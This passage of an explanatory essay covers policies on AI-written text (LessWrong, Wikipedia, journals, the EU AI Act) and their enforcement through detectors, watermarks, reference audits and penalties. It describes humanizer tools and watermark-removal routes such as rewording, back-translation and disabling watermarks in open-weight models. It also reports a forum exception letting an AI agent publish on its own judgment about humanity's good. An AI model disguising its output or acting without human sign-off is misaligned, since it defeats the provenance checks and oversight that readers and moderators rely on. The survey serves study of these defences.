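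Rules of this kind do little for accuracy. Suppose the ecologist asks a model how far newts travel from their ponds, believes the wrong figure it gives her, and includes it in her article in her own words. The sentence still counts as human writing under LessWrong's 2026 rule. One commenter on the policy cared far more about where the facts came from than who had chosen the words, and suggested flagging any fact from a model that nobody had independently verified.

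The forum had already had a similar case, in which moderators promoted a post about solar storms whose author had used language models in the research. A member later reported that an expert had found its plasma physics mostly wrong. The moderator who had defended the post then conceded that it contained more errors than he would have wanted, but he still thought its main thesis was sound and that critics were wrong to focus on the use of AI.

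Defenders of the rule can fairly reply that bad research is an old problem. People copied false claims from search results before they copied them from chatbots, and the remedy in both cases is to check the claims. But this shows that a rule about wording can't replace a duty to verify. The 2025 rule stated that duty, and the 2026 announcement doesn't repeat it. To keep posts both sincere and accurate, a forum needs both rules.

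### Respecting readers' time

The 2025 rule also suggested that authors spend at least one minute on every 50 words of machine-assisted text. For the ecologist's 2,000-word article, that comes to 40 minutes, which the moderators considered enough to read it several times and edit it properly. A reader needs 8 minutes to read it at 250 words a minute. If she posted the draft unread and 100 people each read it for 8 minutes before deciding it was worthless, they would have spent more than 13 hours on it in total.

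A minimum time is a crude measure, since nobody can see how long an author spent, and 40 minutes is too little for an article with 60 citations and far too much for one that only needs a comma added. It is meant to restore the effort that writing used to require. A commenter on the 2026 policy called writing something oneself a "proof-of-work". Readers could assume that someone who had spent a day on an essay thought it was worth the time. One moderator, who would have preferred a stricter rule, thinks authors mainly vouch that each statement is interesting enough to belong in the conversation.

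A policy proposed at LLVM, an open-source project that makes tools for building programs, uses the word "extractive" for low-quality contributions that the sender hasn't reviewed. The sender gets free review and teaching from the maintainers without putting in comparable effort. The proposal applies to design documents, bug reports and comments as well as code.

Automated agents make the imbalance worse. Adair describes a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist that wrote several Wikipedia articles and edited other pages in early March 2026. The editor who proposed the guideline told Adair that an agent can work 24 hours a day and cause more disruption than any person, even one using a model. Requiring people to stand behind every sentence has no effect on an agent nobody supervises.

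The ecologist should pass any rule of this sort. She spent a spring at the ponds, and her article contains information that readers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. But effort is an imperfect measure of value. The 2,000-digit counterexample discussed earlier would be worth posting even if it had taken its author a minute, and a month of work can produce a dull essay. Rules about effort make most sense where reviewers get far more submissions than they can read and must quickly decide which to open.

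### Knowing who wrote a text

Some readers will want to know that a model wrote an article even if it is accurate, sincere and worth reading. Some want to know so they can read it more carefully, while others are reading partly because they want a human author's work. Barkeep49, a prominent Wikipedia editor quoted by Adair, says it matters to Wikipedians that people write their content and hopes readers will come to see the advantages. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) likewise reports that the ban aims to protect a "purely human-written corpus".

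Disclosing that a model wrote a text doesn't help readers who want a human author. NixOS's *Discourse LLM Policy*, for the forum of a community that develops an operating system, therefore bars posts in which a model takes the author's place, even with disclosure. The moderators point out that people come to the forum to have other people refine their views, and that anyone who wants a chatbot's opinion can go to a chatbot. The project's separate policy for its software collection relies on disclosure instead, since users of software mostly care whether it works.

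Academic journals have moved towards requiring authors to disclose their use of AI. In January 2023 *Science* prohibited text from ChatGPT and treated violations as scientific misconduct. By November it allowed such text if authors reported how they had used the tool. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires authors to describe their use of AI in the cover letter and in the appropriate part of the paper. It doesn't let them list a chatbot as an author, because a chatbot can't take responsibility for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. The journals in the *Nature* group exempt copyediting for grammar and style from disclosure, but not the generation of new text.

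Most leading journals in 2026 combine these elements, so the ecologist could submit her article as its sole author. She would have to disclose that a model had drafted it, because drafting goes well beyond copyediting. She would be as responsible for any citation the model invented as for one she had made up herself. Journals can be more permissive about drafting than Wikipedia because their authors sign their work and risk their careers, and because journals expect original research, which often only the authors can vouch for.

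The European Union has made disclosure a legal duty in some circumstances. Article 50 of its AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence that it adopted in 2024, contains two provisions on generated text:

- Companies that provide generative AI systems must mark their output, as far as is technically feasible, so that software can detect it as artificial. They need not do so where the system only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user put in.
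- People and organisations that use AI to produce text must disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The duty doesn't apply to personal, non-professional use.

Both provisions took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment adopted that summer gave companies until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output of systems already on the market, but did not postpone the duty of those who publish.

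The ecologist's article about the effect of a new road on newts concerns a matter of public interest. If a newspaper printed it, neither she nor the newspaper would have to label it, because she reviewed the text and the newspaper would be responsible for it. The company behind the model would still have to mark the output, but readers don't see that mark, and it may not survive her editing.

The exemption makes sense if labels are meant to warn people about text that nobody takes responsibility for. Newspapers have long published work by unnamed sub-editors and agencies, and readers who find an error can complain to the newspaper. But if readers have a right to know whether a person wrote the words, the exemption makes little sense, because exempt text needs no label. The article doesn't specify how careful the review must be. An editor who spends two minutes on a 2,000-word draft might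 claim the exemption, although LessWrong's old guideline would have required 40 minutes.

### Second-language writers and honest ones

Rules against machine wording are hardest on people who write in a language that isn't their own. Suppose the ecologist's first language is Portuguese. Her ideas and argument are her own, but she needs a model to rewrite nearly every sentence. *Nature*'s exemption probably covers her if the model changes only grammar and style. LessWrong's exception for light editing doesn't, because the model has rewritten many sentences in a row. Wikipedia allows basic copyedits but not rewriting, and its essay on large language models treats the two as quite different.

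Defenders of strict rules can answer that she is also less likely than a native speaker to notice when the model has changed her meaning, for example from "may reduce" to "reduces". Wikipedia's translation guideline addresses this risk by requiring a reviewer skilled in both languages. The risk is a good reason to check the text, but not to treat it as the model's work. A fairer rule would let her publish the translation with her Portuguese original, so anyone who doubted a sentence could compare the two. The original would also show that the ideas were hers.

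People who have studied a language may also face suspicion, because readers can take the standard phrases they learned for signs of a machine. Wikipedia's guideline acknowledges that some people write like models and requires more evidence than style before editors impose sanctions. LessWrong's 2025 rule, by contrast, told authors not to use the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators later admitted that the rule had in practice banned model text, and that they had enforced the ban fairly consistently against new users but very inconsistently against established ones.

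A duty to disclose can also put honest authors at a disadvantage. Nanda said that if he had been obliged to label several of his popular posts, he would have broken the rule or published them on his own blog. Other commenters said they mostly skip marked blocks, and one joked that the blocks would show him whom to ignore. Authors who disclose therefore lose readers they would have kept by staying quiet. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found a similar effect in 13 experiments published in 2025, in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the use, so hiding it makes sense only for people who expect not to be caught.

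LessWrong's moderators tried to reduce this penalty by making the blocks hard to notice, with little more than a change of font and the model's name at the top. Many readers then complained that they couldn't tell where a block began or ended, and one at first thought the announcement, which contains a block written by Claude, had broken the rule it announced. A label is only useful if readers notice it, and some who do will be put off. Some commenters proposed labelling human writing instead, which would reward authors for a claim they want to make. It would also reward false claims, but signing a false statement is worse than forgetting a label, and moderators can treat it more severely.

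More detailed labels might help too. Readers learn much more about the ecologist's article from "A model drafted this from my dictated notes, and I checked every claim against my records" than from "AI-generated". The longer label describes what she did to make the article reliable, and it gives careful authors some advantage over careless ones. The moderators are considering ways to show the prompt and how much a person changed the text afterwards, but they worry that a complicated system would confuse authors and readers.

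### If models made fewer mistakes than authors

Suppose an encyclopedia article contains 200 factual claims, and volunteers get 3% of their claims wrong while a model gets 1% wrong. A volunteer's draft would contain six errors on average, and the model's two. Banning the model's drafts would then make the encyclopedia less accurate, and Wales's argument would support lifting the ban.

Two reasons for caution would remain. One model may repeat the same mistake in thousands of articles, which would make it look well supported, whereas different volunteers make different mistakes. Wikipedia also supplies text to search engines, voice assistants and the developers of language models. Alex Lum, a Wikipedia administrator, told Information Age that generated articles risk a feedback loop in which AI makes something up and other systems repeat it. Both are reasons to keep a large body of text that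 models didn't write, though not necessarily to ban models from every article.

A duty to verify would also need revising. In the medical trial described earlier, GPT-4 did better alone than doctors did with its help, so a person who reviews a more accurate system may replace right answers with wrong ones. The duty should instead require authors to check the parts of a text that depend on information only they have. The ecologist should still compare the draft with her field records, because the model has no observations of its own from the ponds. She would have less reason to change what it wrote about newt biology. The exemption in Article 50 would still be justified after this change if its purpose is to ensure that somebody is responsible for a text, but not if its purpose is to make the text more accurate.

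If models wrote excellent articles, rules that protect readers' time would matter less for any single article, because more of what people opened would be worth reading. But a post that adds nothing to a model's answer would still waste the time of readers who could have asked the same model themselves. Maintainers and moderators would also still have limited time to review submissions, however good they were.

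Better models wouldn't weaken the case for rules about sincerity. A model could know more about newts than any ecologist and still be wrong about whether a particular ecologist was surprised by her results. A defender of LessWrong's policy expected to trust authors even less to judge whether a text expresses their own views as models become smarter and more persuasive, because people will more easily accept sentences they wouldn't have written. Alpert's workplace rule would remain sensible for the same reason, and so would the NixOS forum's, as long as its members want to talk to one another.

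A very accurate model might deserve to be read under its own name, which would be more honest than having people sign its work. Some commenters on LessWrong's policy want to give models accounts, let them gain and lose reputation like anyone else, and hold them responsible for what they post. For now, the forum requires an AI agent to work with a person who vouches for the result. It makes one exception, for an agent that has information few people know and has concluded, after careful thought, that publishing it would make a good future for humanity substantially more likely.

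## How can those standards be enforced?

A program that detects machine-written text would probably flag the ecologist's article, even though she checked every claim against her records. It would pass an article that somebody typed by hand, repeating a chatbot's claims without checking them. A program that looks up references might pass the ecologist's article and flag the other one.

Publishers, forums and courts can enforce their rules in four main ways. They can run AI-text detectors, rely on AI companies to mark text as their models generate it, check the claims, or penalise people who publish unchecked work. Detectors and marks give evidence about where the wording came from, so they suit rules about authorship and disclosure, while checking claims suits rules about accuracy. Penalties are fair only when they are based on evidence from at least one of the other three methods.

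### How detectors work

The simplest detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a text is, and treat a long run of probable tokens as a sign that a model wrote it. But people write predictable sentences too, especially in scientific papers, where "these results suggest that" is a standard phrase.

Pangram, a commercial detector, is a language model trained to classify text. Its developers, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, explained in 2024 that they paired human texts with machine-written ones of similar length on the same subject, so that the model had to learn differences in wording rather than topic. They then looked for human texts that it mistook for machine-written ones and trained it further on those. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) explains that Pangram divides a text into segments, gives each a probability of being machine-written,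 and then produces an overall score and a label. The score measures how much the wording resembles a model's, so it doesn't show who had the ideas or whether anyone checked them.

### What independent tests found

Researchers can measure detectors' false alarms on text from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, because people almost certainly wrote it. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran the detectors Pangram and GPTZero on 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and neither flagged any. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period in which any flag was probably a mistake. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that both detectors correctly classified 200 human texts and 200 machine-written ones. The 200 human texts are a limited test, because a detector with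 a false-alarm rate of 1.5% would still have about a one in twenty chance of classifying them all correctly.

Detectors also miss some machine-written text. When Karr and colleagues had a Google model write new abstracts from the full articles, Pangram missed under 3% and GPTZero about 15%. Pangram did worse in other languages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that it detected only 71% of the non-English machine text tested. The two detectors also disagree. Of 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated, GPTZero classified 108 as human.

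Edited text is harder to judge. Karr and colleagues gave the Google model people's abstracts and asked it to improve the prose. It was told to make at least some changes and to make the text sound more human, which goes beyond correcting grammar. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Whether these flags are errors depends on the rule being enforced. A flag would be correct on LessWrong, which would count a substantial rewrite as a model's output, but wrong at a university that lets students polish their own work this way.

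Karr and colleagues then ran the model's abstracts through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to get it past detectors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged 4% or fewer of the rewritten abstracts. A student who openly has a model polish an essay is therefore more likely to face an accusation than one who has a model write it and then disguises it. The researchers didn't check whether the disguised abstracts still made scientific sense, so the rewriting may have made them worse.

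Second-language writers have particular reason to worry about false alarms from AI detectors. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written and sent to a professional editing service before ChatGPT came out. At standard settings, the detectors' false-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and the four that relied on simple measures of predictability flagged nearly everything. Human editing raised one detector's false-alarm rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%.

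One of the three researchers works for the company that supplied the manuscripts. They also didn't test Pangram or GPTZero, so their results aren't evidence that either is unfair to the ecologist. But the results show that a university can't assume one detector is safe for its foreign students just because another did well.

### Why a good detector can accuse many innocent people

Suppose a forum receives 10,000 posts, and its detector flags 95% of the machine-written ones and 1% of the human ones. How far the moderators can trust a flag depends on how many of the posts are machine-written.

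| Machine-written posts | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 950 | 90 | 9% |
| 100 (1%) | 95 | 99 | 51% |

In the second case, the detector classifies nearly 99% of all posts correctly, but half of the authors it flags are innocent, because 1% of the human-written posts is more than all the machine-written ones.

A lower false-alarm rate makes a detector's flags much more reliable. If the detector flagged only 0.01% of human posts, about the rate in the web-page test, it would wrongly flag about one post in the second case instead of 99. Disguising machine-written posts makes the flags less reliable. If all the machine-written posts in the first case had gone through a humanizer and the detector caught only 4% of them, it would correctly flag 40 posts and wrongly flag 90.

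Moderators can use a detector to estimate roughly how much of a forum's content is machine-written, even if it is too unreliable to justify accusing anyone. In the first case, it flags 1,040 posts, or 10.4%. Subtracting the 1% false positive rate leaves 9.4%, and dividing that by 94%, the difference between the 95% detection rate and the false positive rate, gives 10%. This works only if the moderators know both rates for posts like theirs.

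### The EA Forum's automatic labels

The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site about how to do the most good, first asked authors to disclose their use of models. This failed because some people who had used a model only for research, or not at all, added unnecessary disclosures, while others posted low-effort generated text with a note claiming that they had edited it substantially and endorsed it.

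The moderators had been running Pangram privately to settle doubtful cases and thought it "remarkably accurate". On 3 July 2026 they stopped requiring authors to disclose and started labelling new posts automatically. Depending on its Pangram score, a post gets no label, "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators use broad bands to avoid relying on exact scores, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little machine text get no label. Authors can see their label by saving a draft, and can ask the moderators to review it.

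Automatic labels remove the advantage that dishonest authors had over honest ones, as long as the dishonest ones don't disguise their text. A mistaken label also does less harm than a failed degree, so a forum can tolerate errors that a university can't. But the moderators' experience is limited evidence of Pangram's accuracy, since they could easily miss machine text that Pangram also missed. The draft preview is fair to honest authors, but it also lets dishonest ones revise until the label disappears.

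The labels help readers who want to know whether a person chose the words. But like LessWrong's marked blocks, they don't show whether anyone checked the facts.

### Marking text at the source

Detectors have to infer a text's origin from its style. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a company adds as its model generates text. Watermarking is one way for companies to meet their duty under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act to mark their output.

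John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a well-known method in 2023. Each time the model is about to produce a token, a secret key and the previous token together divide the vocabulary into a "green" part and a "red" part, which here are equal halves. The software slightly raises the chances of the green tokens before it picks one. Readers notice nothing, because the division changes at every step, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. If G of a text's T tokens are green, the test is

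z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

About half the tokens in ordinary text should be green, and z is the number of standard deviations by which a text's green count exceeds half. For 200 tokens of which 140 are green, z is 40/7.07, or about 5.7. Fewer than one in ten million ordinary texts would score that high. The false-alarm rate comes from the arithmetic, so it should be much the same whether or not English is the writer's first language, which is a big advantage over detectors.

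The method needs a fairly long text. If 14 tokens out of 20 are green, the proportion is the same, but ordinary text would have at least that many about 6% of the time. Editing weakens the pattern. If the ecologist rewrote half of the 200 tokens, about 120 would be green. Ordinary text reaches that number about 0.3% of the time, so a forum with 9,900 human posts would have nearly 30 false alarms. The pattern is also weak where the model has little choice of words. After "To be or not to", almost any model will produce "be", whichever colour it is.

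Other methods avoid changing the model's probabilities. Scott Aaronson, who worked on the problem at OpenAI, proposed replacing the random draw with one that looks random but depends on a key. Google uses a watermark called SynthID-Text in Gemini. Its developers reported in 2024 that, across nearly 20 million responses, users rated watermarked answers about as highly as unwatermarked ones.

Determined users can get round all of these methods. They can have a second model reword the text, translate it into another language and back, or run an open-weight model on their own computer with the watermark switched off. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues argued in 2023 that anyone who can make small changes to a text and judge whether it is still good can eventually remove any watermark of this kind. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had an accurate method but was hesitant to release it, partly because rewording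 defeats it and partly because it might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. So although a strong watermark is good evidence that a model produced a text, the lack of one is hardly any evidence that a person wrote it.

### Looking up the references

Checking whether a cited work exists is much easier than checking most claims. A model working from memory can invent references, as it can other facts. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues searched for invented references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026, and published their results in *The Lancet* in May 2026.

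CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a program that looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record with what the paper claimed to cite. If the two didn't match, the program searched four databases for the cited work. The reference counted as an ordinary error if the work existed under another identifier, and as a fabrication if it appeared nowhere. The review found 4,046 fabrications in 2,810 papers, out of 97.1 million references checked. The share of papers with at least one fabrication rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025, and to 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

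About 91% of the 4,046 references the program called fabricated really were, or roughly 3,700. Fabrications were so rare that reaching 91% required wrongly flagging only about four in every million real references. A program that wrongly flagged 0.01% of real references would have produced 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the number of fabrications reported.

The researchers didn't measure what share of all fabrications the program caught. As Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) points out, they also left out references without a PubMed identifier, which an invented work is less likely to have. The true number of fabrications is therefore probably higher. The researchers couldn't determine the causes, which may include careless use of language models and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent papers).

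A second audit covers more fields. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up the titles of 111 million references from PubMed Central, a library of published biomedical papers, and from three sites where researchers post papers before peer review: arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. Some real works are missing from every database, so they measured how many titles had been missing before language models came into wide use and counted only the increase as invented. They estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025. By August of that year, the rate was 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities.

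The two audits give very different figures for biomedical papers. Topaz and colleagues found about 51 fabrications per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025, which is roughly 0.013% of references, given the 39 or so they checked per paper. Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27% for PubMed Central in August 2025, about twenty times as high. The missing identifiers may explain much of the gap, but some of Zhao and colleagues' increase could also come from real works that the databases don't cover. Both audits still found a steep rise from 2024.

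Moderators and reviewers catch a minority of invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those in papers submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. They tracked 2,241 bioRxiv papers through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there after peer review. Most affected papers have only one or two among dozens of real references, so a reviewer is unlikely to notice them. Publishers have also been slow to act. At the time of the audit by Topaz and colleagues, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers it identified, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of Topaz's co-authors works.

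### What checking tools catch

Authors and editors can run their own checks. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found that 33 were invented or seriously wrong and 71 were sound.

| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
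|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Nearly a third of these references were bad, far more than in ordinary papers. If RefChecker performed the same way on 1,000 references, four of them fake, it would flag all or nearly all of the fakes along with about 500 sound ones. Three documents are too few for a reliable rate, but a person clearly has to review what these tools flag.

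Researchers who checked flagged references by hand found many innocent explanations. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 2,950 language-technology papers that their program had flagged and confirmed an invented reference in only 295, of which 20 were from 2024 and 275 from 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027), a paper for a February 2027 conference, describes a check of 828 references whose authors didn't seem to match the publisher's records. In 229 cases, the printed reference was correct and the publisher's database was wrong.

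Checking citations may also become harder. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that seem to exist only because other papers cite them. A tool that accepts such an entry as proof that a work exists will fail to catch the fake citation.

A real reference that doesn't support the claim is a harder problem. The model might cite a real study for how far newts travel from their ponds when the study only counted eggs, and every tool in the table could pass that citation. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, explains why such errors survive even in AI search tools built for researchers. These tools retrieve real papers, have a model write an answer that cites them, and use ordinary code to confirm that each cited paper was among those retrieved. Tay checked 100 references from two such tools and found that none were invented. But the code doesn't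 check whether the model described a paper correctly. Some newer programs compare a claim with the full text of its source, but none can guarantee the result, so for now the ecologist still has to read the newt study.

### Penalties

In May 2026 arXiv announced a penalty for authors who don't check a model's work. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, said offenders would get a one-year ban, after which arXiv would accept their papers only after a reputable peer-reviewed venue had. In CERN Courier (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, describes a slightly milder practice in which only some authors will need prior peer review, depending on what they did, and typically only for their next three papers.

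arXiv's penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors didn't check. Dietterich's examples, quoted by 404 Media, include invented references and sentences the model addressed to the author, such as an offer to change a summary. The Next Web reports that a moderator must find the evidence, a section chair must confirm it, and the author can appeal. Because arXiv allows authors to use models, it only has to show that nobody read the result properly, which avoids the uncertainty of detectors.

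An invented reference is weaker evidence of AI use than a leftover message from a chatbot. Sakai and colleagues point out that authors may copy invented references from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using a model themselves. They argue that an invented reference alone shouldn't lead to immediate penalties, and would rather give authors a tool for checking papers before submission. But an author who copied a fake reference without using AI still failed to check the source.

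Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can apply the rule widely. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he notes that, by Zhao and colleagues' figures, arXiv would face thousands of offending papers a year, each needing a decision and possibly an appeal. If arXiv pursues only a few, he says, authors will have little reason to change their behaviour.

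Gault (2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. In October it limited each author to two submissions a month. The limit protects moderators' time without anyone having to decide who used a model, but it also delays careful authors who write a lot. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

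A conference can check more thoroughly because it handles fewer papers. The organisers of ACL 2026, a leading conference on language technology, used software to check the final versions of accepted papers and had experts review everything it flagged. The organisers then rejected more than 100 papers for citing works that don't exist, according to ACL (2026). Authors could resubmit through the normal process.

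Courts have penalised invented citations since 2023, when a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers had continued to defend the cases after the court questioned the citations. In June 2025 the High Court in London warned that lawyers who cite fake cases could face referral to their regulator, contempt proceedings or, in the worst instances, a criminal investigation. Courts are better placed than arXiv to catch offenders, because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up each case.

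It is unclear whether any of these measures reduces errors. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations, reasoning that fines and embarrassment evidently weren't deterring people. But lawyers were also using models more, and without the fines there might have been even more invented citations. The two large audits can't show whether arXiv's ban works because their data end before it began, in August 2025 (Zhao and colleagues) and February 2026 (Topaz and colleagues). A better test would compare the change in arXiv's rate of invented references after May 2026 with the change on a similar site that had no such penalty. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of the ban from that of the October limit.

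Even if invented references become rarer, authors may not have become more careful. An author who switches from a chatbot to one of the search tools that Tay tested will probably stop citing papers that don't exist, but may still not have read any of the papers cited. arXiv would then have much less evidence that is incontrovertible.
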